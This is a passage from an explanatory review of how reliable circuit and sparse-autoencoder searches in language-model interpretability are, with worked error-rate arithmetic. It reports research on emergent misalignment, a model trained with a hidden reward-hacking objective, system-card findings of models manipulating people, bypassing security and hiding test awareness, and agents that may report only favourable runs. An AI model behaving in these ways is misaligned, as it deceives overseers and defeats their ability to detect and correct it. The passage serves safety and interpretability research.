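Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the correct next token without going through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

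Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing the head shrinks the divisor and scales up whatever remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The score falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

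Removal tests can therefore miss components that do contribute.

### Counting the circuits that fit

In a small enough network, one can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for tiny networks that had learned logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits made no errors. Each had about 536 valid interpretations of what its neurons compute, for about 45,000 explanations in all. They also started with candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behave accordingly, which gave 159 perfect matches. The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network, and a network trained to recognise handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits.

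If someone reported each of the 85 XOR circuits as *the* mechanism, at least 84 of the reports would be false, an FDP of 99%. If they claimed only that each circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, none of the reports would be false. Méloux and colleagues leave open which claim researchers should aim for. Any working explanation may be enough to predict or control a network, but understanding how it computes requires stricter criteria.

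Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that can do a task with every other edge set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. For the task with John and Mary, they found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, yet shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

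This is good evidence against a unique circuit, but the two circuits aren't interchangeable in the way that m₁ and m₂ are. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the network interferes. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. When they collected 20 circuits, 11 edges appeared in all of them, where chance would predict none. Those 11 edges alone could do the task more than 90% of the time.

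They then cut the core down to three edges, which still achieved 86.7%. In the full model, these three edges behave much like the toy example:

| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing edges one at a time would miss all three. But the three-edge circuit may not show how GPT-2 normally does the task. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and then to the output, and nothing in it controls where the head attends. Earlier researchers found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. If it attends evenly to the whole sentence, it will lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". The pruned network could therefore get most answers right by counting names, whether or not the full model does the task that way.

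Chen and colleagues also tested ACDC, a widely used algorithm that removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. When they varied the arbitrary order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer, it selected 608 edges at least once, but only 174 of them appeared in every circuit. We would expect this from a pruning algorithm when some edges can substitute for others.

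### Different circuits for rare and common words

Two different circuits may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth, control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three fresh datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

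At first, the models seemed to handle rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. But the differences in overlap were small, and circuits from the same band also differed considerably:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
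|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

The last column gives accuracy as a share of the full circuit's. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict for the larger models. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters.

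They also measured how well the remaining edges transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one band's specific edges to the all-five core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other bands. The second gain was 97% of the first in this model, and 81% to 96% in the other four models. They describe the added edges as found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the original band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that they added all of the circuit's edges outside the core. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, but provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

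In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, compared with 72% for circuits from the common bands on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the models with more than 70M parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they report the result for the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. By then the model has largely computed the answer, so the swap may transfer the answer without showing how the model computed it.

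A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task designed to require two separate mechanisms. The first token determined which of two rules the model had to follow, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of the ten, disabling the attention heads damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs damaged only recall. In all six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

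The method can therefore detect a large difference, at least in small networks built to have one. In the main experiment, it had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge for every word position at once, so it can't show whether rare and common words use the same edge at different positions.

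A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. The edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy, and only one model had a significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 percentage points. But rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer worked better in the opposite direction from the first experiment.

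A loose evaluation can also make a claim about particular edges look well supported when most of the accuracy depends on edges outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This looser evaluation raised the accuracy of the all-five core by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M.

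### Prompts that do use different circuits

Other experiments found differences that seem to be real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 variants of four tasks, which differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. It tests whether a circuit found on one variant works about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit does. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

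In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These results conflict less with those of Makou and colleagues than they seem to. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, while finding the eighth item in a list may require different steps from finding the first. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. By this standard, the common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B might well count as transferring in only one direction. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

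A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In the same paper, the Llama 3.1 8B circuits for addition and for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 or less on each other's task. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit contains two mechanisms.

The paper's remedy is to group prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping mostly separated the two variants, although the researchers had specified the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

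*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the task with John and Mary. The circuits formed two clusters in GPT-2, according to which name came first, but clustered by wording in Pythia-160M.

In GPT-2, both clusters contained an attention head that copies the answer to the output, but the head used different signals in each cluster to find the answer. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair, and when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Two circuits can contain the same component and still work differently, so comparing lists of their components would not reveal the difference.

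A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are tentative. Franco and colleagues tested whether each description fitted the texts where its signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. At an FDR of 5%, 63% of the descriptions passed in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A false discovery here is a description that fits no better than chance, so a description that counts as a correct discovery might still be only roughly accurate.

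### Error rates for groups of components

Ordinary FDR control requires every candidate to be either null or not. When components can replace one another, it may be better to test them as a group. A group is null if disabling all its members together changes the output by no more than a minimum effect δ. In the toy example, m₁ and m₂ are each null when removed alone, but the pair is not. The group-level FDR is the expected share of reported groups that are null. Geneticists accept a similar loss of detail when they test whole genes instead of single variants, but a circuit group may need to include components from distant parts of the model.

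A group counts as a true discovery even if most of its members do nothing. Suppose a search reports 20 groups of ten edges, one group is null, and each of the others contains two edges that matter. The group-level false discovery proportion is 5%, but 162 of the 200 edges, or 81%, are irrelevant. The irrelevant edges might not matter for monitoring the mechanism, but they would be a problem for anyone who wants to edit it without side effects.

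Researchers could also make almost any group pass by enlarging it, since disabling the whole model always has an effect. One safeguard is to drop each member in turn and check whether disabling the rest has a smaller effect. If an idle component m₃ joins m₁ and m₂, disabling just m₁ and m₂ has the same effect as disabling all three. But disabling just m₂ and m₃ doesn't affect the output. This check can remove idle members, but it would have to use different prompts from the final test.

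Finding groups of substitutes is harder than testing them. The edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, and some groups will contain more than two edges. Repeated circuit searches could suggest candidates, such as two edges where nearly every circuit contains at least one of them but few contain both. None of the circuit studies above reports an error rate for such groups.

Keeping edges that appear in most circuits is simpler, but the error rate of this rule depends on the size of the circuits. Suppose that no edges matter and that each circuit is a random selection of edges. In Pythia-1.4B, where a circuit contains about 2.8% of 80,581 edges, about 17 edges would appear in at least three of five circuits by chance. In Pythia-70M, where a typical circuit contains about 409 of 1,324 edges (31%), about 232 edges would pass by chance, so the rule provides much less protection. In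 both models, an edge that ACDC selects repeatedly because of a systematic error would still pass.

Researchers can instead make a claim about a set of circuits, for example that each one reproduces at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit in the set is then a false discovery if its true score is below 90%, and two circuits with no edges in common can both be correct. Such a claim doesn't identify which circuit the model normally uses. The set can even include circuits that work only because pruning has removed everything else, as may be true of the three-edge circuit in GPT-2.

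Claims about groups or sets also have to specify which prompts they cover. If a group has an effect of 0.8 on one prompt in fifty and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.016. A search with a minimum effect of 0.05 would discard the group, although it might be essential on those prompts. Testing each type of prompt separately avoids this but multiplies the number of tests, so 1,000 groups and 15 types of prompt would require a correction for 15,000 tests.

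If the claim extends to other models, researchers also have to decide what makes two mechanisms the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that there isn't even a precise notion of a valid interpretation. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) suggests comparing mechanisms by their function, their position, when they develop in training, how they interact with other components, or where they lie in the space of the model's weights.

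Trott tried this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. These heads generally emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more than their timing. The claim that some head learns to do this at around that stage would therefore usually hold in another run of the same model, but would often be false if it specified the head by number.

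## How reliable are searches for deception, hidden goals and other safety-relevant mechanisms?

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The results, summarised in Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), included latents related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. But language models learn from a lot of text about liars, so we should expect latents that respond to such text, and finding one doesn't mean that the model deceives anyone. Later searches have looked for latents that change what a model does.

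### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. If the examples contain bad advice on a narrow subject, the model can become malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, they asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank.

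*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) searched GPT-4o for the latents behind emergent misalignment. It ranked latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, then amplified the top ones in the original model to see whether the model started giving malicious answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar search on four open models. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out.

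| | Wang and colleagues | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ranked | 2.1 million | 131,000 or 262,000 per SAE |
| Kept after ranking | 1,000 | 200 in each direction, for each of three subjects |
| Chosen by label | none | about 30 per model |
| Causal test | all 1,000 at one strength, then the best 40 at 15 strengths | all 30 or so, at several strengths |
| Prompts | the same 44 for ranking and steering | 44 for ranking, 8 for steering |
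| Result | the 10 strongest latents | 20% of those steered caused misalignment |
| Error rate | none | none, but a comparison with random latents |

Wang and colleagues ran 1,600 steering experiments, counting each steering strength as a separate experiment. The latent with the strongest steering effect ranked tenth by activation. They call it the "toxic persona" latent because it activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it in misaligned models made them behave better.

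Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents and to steer with them, so the latents might not matter on other prompts. They partly addressed this by later steering on a broader set of prompts, where the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

The ranking may be a bigger weakness. When Wang and colleagues repeated it with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent fell from 10th to 58th place, and two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. A search based on the second ranking would never have steered those two, and it might have found others that the published search missed.

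As a control for the steering results, Vetter and colleagues tested whether amplifying almost any latent would make a model malicious. In three of their models, they steered 50 random latents from the same top 200. At the best strength for each latent, the random ones produced misaligned answers 0.06% of the time in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The latents chosen by label averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%, respectively.

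These figures give a rough error rate. An average of 0.06% over 50 latents adds up to only 3%, so no random latent in Gemma 2 or Llama can have reached a misalignment rate of 5%. In Qwen, at most two can have, which makes at most 2 of 150 overall, or 1.3%. The chosen latents reached 5% about 21 percentage points more often, or about 22% of the time. If 1.3% of the chosen latents would have reached 5% anyway, then roughly 6% of those that did are false discoveries. The true figure could be higher, because 150 random latents are too few to measure such a small rate precisely.

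This estimate covers only whether amplifying a latent causes misalignment, not whether a misaligned model relies on that latent. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the latents that induced the most misalignment did not reliably improve the misaligned models' behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly distinguishes a description that fits a misaligned model from a cause that can be kept out of the model. Steering against a trait at a single layer doesn't always prevent a model from acquiring it.

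Vetter and colleagues also found that a latent's rank by activation did not predict how well it steered. They could check this only among latents that had passed the screen, but the result suggests the cutoff at 200 may have excluded some effective ones.

### An audit with a known answer

Wang and colleagues point out that their search was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that triggered it. Someone auditing a new model may have neither.

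In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment closer to that situation. Its researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. SAE latents were among the tools they used.

Because the organisers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers, which is impossible in an ordinary audit. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the experiment can't show how often a team would "find" one in a model that has none. It also doesn't yield a false discovery rate, because it tested whole investigations instead of lists of latents.

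In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run similar audits. They gave the agents a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Agents with this tool outperformed those without it, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

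The tool is trained to reconstruct accurately, not to produce true descriptions. There is also no fixed list of candidates, since a description can contain any claim. An error rate would therefore have to be based on the claims that auditors take from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the cases they present with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

### Latents in system cards

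Developers now use such methods on models they are about to release and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. For example, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used latents for deception, cheating on tasks, test awareness and distress to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that the system flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes in which the model had manipulated people or bypassed security.

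If a latent's threshold is the 99th percentile of its activations on the transcripts being searched, it flags 1% of them however well the model behaves, so that 1% is not an error rate. Twenty unrelated latents would together flag about 18%. This does little harm if people then read the flagged transcripts to see whether the model bypassed a security measure, though they can't tell from the text what the model represented internally while it did so.

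*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this problem for the same system card. Anthropic used both SAE latents and "emotion vectors" (directions associated with particular emotions), but did not report both for the most important episodes of misbehaviour. Peiris argues that this leaves open whether the vectors track something that functions like an emotion or only the kind of situation the model is in.

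In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes its use of SAE latents and other interpretability methods as experimental. When its researchers inhibited the model's representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator, according to results from the card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One possible explanation is that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. Another is that the same representations also help it recognise misuse, in which case it would still have them in real use and the label "test awareness" would be in doubt.

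The reliability of these searches has become more important. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model is often aware of being tested and doesn't always say so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of particular incidents.

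### The label is a separate claim

Labels such as "deception" often come from a language model, and they can be wrong even when the latent's effect is real. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that such labels tend to be too broad and to fail to reflect that some latents have several unrelated meanings. Part of the problem is how researchers test labels. They commonly check whether someone who knows only the label can predict which sentences activate the latent, and this is too easy when the inactive sentences are unrelated to the label.

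Suppose a latent responds to sarcasm but is labeled "deception". Sarcastic people say things they don't mean, so a judge might well expect the latent to be active on sarcastic sentences and inactive on sentences about the weather. The label would then score highly. Plain lies with no sarcasm would expose the mistake, because the judge would expect activity where there is none. Ma and colleagues make wrong labels easier to detect by selecting inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones.

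Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their strongest latent. It responds to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and especially to those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. The latent's peak activation distinguished these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result better supports the label "persona". By contrast, their label for another of the ten latents, "misc. fiction/narration", does not help explain why amplifying it causes misalignment.

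Labelling errors come on top of the false discoveries that FDR control limits. If 95% of the latents on a list have a real effect and 70% of those have accurate labels, only about two thirds of the list has both. Wrong labels can also hide real mechanisms. Vetter and colleagues used labels to decide which latents to steer, so they probably never ran the causal test on any mislabelled persona latent.

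### When AI agents run the search

An AI agent can write prompts, run experiments and revise its hypotheses without supervision. It can therefore try far more analyses than a person would, and may report only the one that worked. If an agent tests a latent with no effect in 20 independent ways, each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave one such agent, Claude Opus 4.1, six circuits that human researchers had already explained and asked it to work out what each component does. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component, over an average of 4.5 rounds. It was meant to list three to five hypotheses in each round, so it could consider about 20 per component before reporting one. A reader of the final report would not know how many it had considered.

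The agent's explanations matched the published ones about as well as a simpler system's did. The simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one step. Some of the agreement may come from memory, because Claude could recite the published components of the John and Mary circuit and their functions. But memory did not explain all of it, because both systems did much worse when Haklay and colleagues replaced more than 70% of the experimental results with noise.

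The published explanations weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in ordinary text that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also scored how well each system grouped heads with similar functions, by swapping the heads' weights and measuring how much the output changed. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's groupings scored an average of −0.02 over 15 runs, while the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. The agent's best run scored 0.30, so someone who saw only that run would conclude that the agent had beaten the experts. Haklay and colleagues suggest using this score to choose between runs, which is reasonable only if researchers report the number of runs and don't present the best score as typical.

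*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small networks built to follow known programs. The agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the network's task. Two language models graded each description from 0 to 1, and the lower grade counted.

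| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description grade | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. Newer models may do better, but how the models failed matters for error control. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, then failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

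The agent's stopping rule adds to the risk, because the agent keeps proposing hypotheses until a test supports one and then moves on. If each wrong hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. Both studies also gave the agents only components that belonged to a circuit, so they don't show how often an agent would invent a role for a component that does nothing.

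### Controlling the FDR while the search continues

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts all the p-values, so it can't start until the last test is finished. An agent that chooses each test after seeing earlier results needs online FDR control, which sets each test's threshold before that test is run. One simple rule, LOND, gives test number i a share of the allowed error rate, for example 0.05 / (i × (i + 1)). These shares add up to 0.05 over an endless series of tests. LOND then multiplies the share by one plus the number of discoveries so far to get the threshold.

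| Test | Share | Discoveries so far | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.010 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.012 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.300 | no |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.0075 | 0.006 | yes |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 3 | 0.0067 | 0.020 | no |

To prove this, suppose there are D discoveries before test i. If test i produces a false discovery, the final list has at least D + 1 entries, so this error adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the FDP. The chance of the error is at most the test's threshold, which is its share times (D + 1). Multiplying the two bounds shows that test i adds at most its share to the expected FDP. The shares add up to 5%, so the expected FDP is at most 5%.

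The proof requires each p-value to be valid regardless of earlier results, which the agent can ensure by using new prompts for each test. It also requires a complete log of the tests. After 50 failures, the threshold for test 51 is about 0.00002. An agent that left those failures out of its log would treat the test as its first and use 0.025, a threshold more than a thousand times higher.

### False alarms and missed mechanisms

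When a search wrongly reports a deception latent, researchers usually lose some time on follow-up experiments. A missed mechanism can be worse, because a developer may take the lack of findings as evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on its alignment assessment to argue that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

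How much finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective depends on the search's power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects real objectives 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects them 60% of the time, the chance is still about 4%. A search that never detects anything has an FDR of zero but leaves the chance at 10%.

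False alarms can also do harm. If a developer retrains a model to suppress a latent that has nothing to do with deception, the model may lose a useful ability while the real problem remains. Controlling the FDR limits false alarms but not missed mechanisms. Estimating how often a search misses mechanisms requires models with known mechanisms, such as the one with the planted objective, but planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones.

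### Are strong causal tests enough?

One could argue that an exploratory search needs no formal error control as long as strong causal tests follow, because it doesn't matter how researchers found a candidate if steering or patching then confirms it.

The random latents that Vetter and colleagues steered partly support this, since very few produced much misalignment. But if 1% of irrelevant latents pass, testing 30 will produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, and testing 1,000 will produce about ten on average. Wang and colleagues steered 1,000 latents and kept ten. Those ten are unlikely to be chance findings, because they had the strongest effects and suppressing them in other models reduced misalignment. If the effects were weaker, a list of ten could easily consist of false positives.

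The argument therefore holds for the ranking step, where a poor candidate only wastes an experiment, but not for the causal tests if researchers run hundreds of them and report the best. Those tests need new prompts and a correction for the number of tests run.

Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the causal test measures the wrong thing. For example, faithfulness scores are sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports that how often this happens depends on the kind of intervention used in the evaluation.

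## How would one design a search with a known error rate?

This illustrative design searches one million SAE latents for those that make a model lie for money. Its figures are invented unless a source is named.

### Fixing the claim first

The model plays a salesperson and is told in the prompt that a used car has faulty brakes. A customer asks whether the car has any known faults. The salesperson earns a commission in one version of the prompt and a fixed salary in the other. The outcome is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", which is 2 higher on average with the commission.

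To test a latent, the researchers run the salary prompt, set the latent to its value from the commission prompt and measure how much the lead changes. They choose a minimum effect of 0.02, or 1% of the total, so a false discovery is a latent whose average effect is no larger than 0.02 in either direction.

That average depends on which prompts it covers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so a result from one template may not hold for another. The researchers running the search therefore write 2,500 scenarios with different goods, faults and wording, and make one pair of prompts from each.

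The search would not count ten paraphrases of one scenario as ten independent observations. Doing so is pseudoreplication, a common mistake in other fields too. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of Nature Neuroscience and suspected it in another 36%.

The researchers set aside 500 pairs for discovery, 1,000 for testing and 1,000 for estimating effect sizes, and write down every rule before running the test pairs. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a similar protocol, with one dataset for developing the method, one for checking that it runs and one for a single final test.

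A written plan also keeps failures visible. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption in SAEs, preregistered a measure that gave the opposite of the predicted result, because it partly reflected the size of each family of latents. The researchers reported this, developed a new measure on a discovery set and confirmed it on families they had not yet scored.

### From a million latents to 2,000

Attribution patching scores all one million latents on the 500 discovery pairs in 1,500 passes, and the researchers keep the 2,000 with the largest average scores. Guo and colleagues provide some support for ranking latents this way. When removing a single latent had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe.

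If most latents have no effect and every score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, a latent with an effect of 0.05 passes this screen 99% of the time. But if attribution patching underestimates that effect by half, the latent passes only 38% of the time.

The researchers then patch the survivors exactly on the 1,000 test pairs. This takes 2 million patched runs, compared with a billion for patching every latent. Running fewer tests also relaxes the Bonferroni threshold for a 5% family-wise error rate, from 0.05 / 1,000,000 (5 in 100 million) to 0.05 / 2,000 (2.5 in 100,000).

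Wasserman and Roeder (2007) justify this for regression in *High-dimensional variable selection*, with a method they call "screen and clean". They split the data into three parts. They use the first to fit candidate models, the second to choose one, and the third to test the chosen model's variables, correcting for multiple testing only across those variables. When they let the last two steps share data, the threshold they could prove valid was "hopelessly large".

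Their guarantee also requires the screen to keep every real variable, because leaving one out of a regression can make variables correlated with it look real. Patching doesn't have this requirement because it changes each latent directly. If the screen drops a real latent, the search misses it, but its absence doesn't create false positives among the latents that remain.

### What goes wrong if the prompts are reused

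Suppose that none of the million latents has any effect, and that the researchers test whether each effect is exactly zero. The 2,000 largest scores will all have p-values below about 0.002. If patching on the same prompts reproduced these scores, 25 latents would pass the Bonferroni threshold (1,000,000 × 0.000025). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at an FDR of 5% would accept the entire list, because its limit for the largest of the 2,000 p-values is 0.05.

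Attribution and patching scores don't agree perfectly, so the actual damage would be smaller. It depends on how strongly the chance errors in the two scores correlate:

| Prompts for patching | Correlation of errors | Expected to pass Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0.05 | nothing, 95% of the time |
| Same | 0.5 | about 4 | about 200 |
| Same | 1 | 25 | all 2,000 |

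These figures assume normally distributed scores that are independent between latents. Every latent in the last column is a false discovery.

*Filtering, FDR and power* describes a genomics team that discarded genes whose activity had changed little, which lengthened its list of findings from 22 to 65 at a nominal FDR of 5%. The team checked 33 genes on the longer list by another method and seven failed, which implies a true FDR of 11% to 20%.

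Screening and testing on the same data is safe if, for candidates with no effect, the screening score is independent of the test result. *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions using a combination of screening testing* relies on this condition. Attribution scores don't meet it, because a prompt that happens to exaggerate a latent's attribution score will often exaggerate its patching score too.

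Another option, called selective inference, is to reuse the data and correct the test for the selection. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, give an example. Scientists measure many quantities, keep those with a z-score beyond 1 in either direction, and test them at the usual cutoff of 1.96. A quantity with no effect has a 31.7% chance of being kept and a 5% chance of passing the test, so 5/31.7, or 16%, of the tested quantities with no effect come out significant. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 lowers this to 5%.

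The same correction shows why screening doesn't loosen the threshold when the test reuses the screening score. A latent with no effect survives the screen with probability 0.002, so the p-value of each surviving latent has to be divided by 0.002. For the corrected p-value to be below 0.000025, the original must be below 0.00000005, which is the Bonferroni threshold for all million latents.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step, and Fithian and colleagues show that more powerful tests generally exist. The results also depend on the random split, which *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls a "p-value lottery". The usual remedy is to repeat the split many times and combine the p-values. In *Data splitting with e-values*, Vovk instead proposes e-values, which are easier to combine because an average of e-values is still an e-value.

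These drawbacks matter most when data are scarce. Interpretability researchers can usually write more prompts, so splitting is the better choice for them. It also lets them explore the discovery prompts however they like. Selective inference requires a formal description of how the selection was made, as Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection*, and informal exploration rarely has one.

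If the researchers dislike the results, change the screen and retest on the same 1,000 pairs, they are again reusing data. Writing another 1,000 scenarios is simpler than using the algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), which lets analysts consult held-out data repeatedly by restricting what they learn from it.

### How many prompts are enough?

The number of independent test pairs needed is approximately

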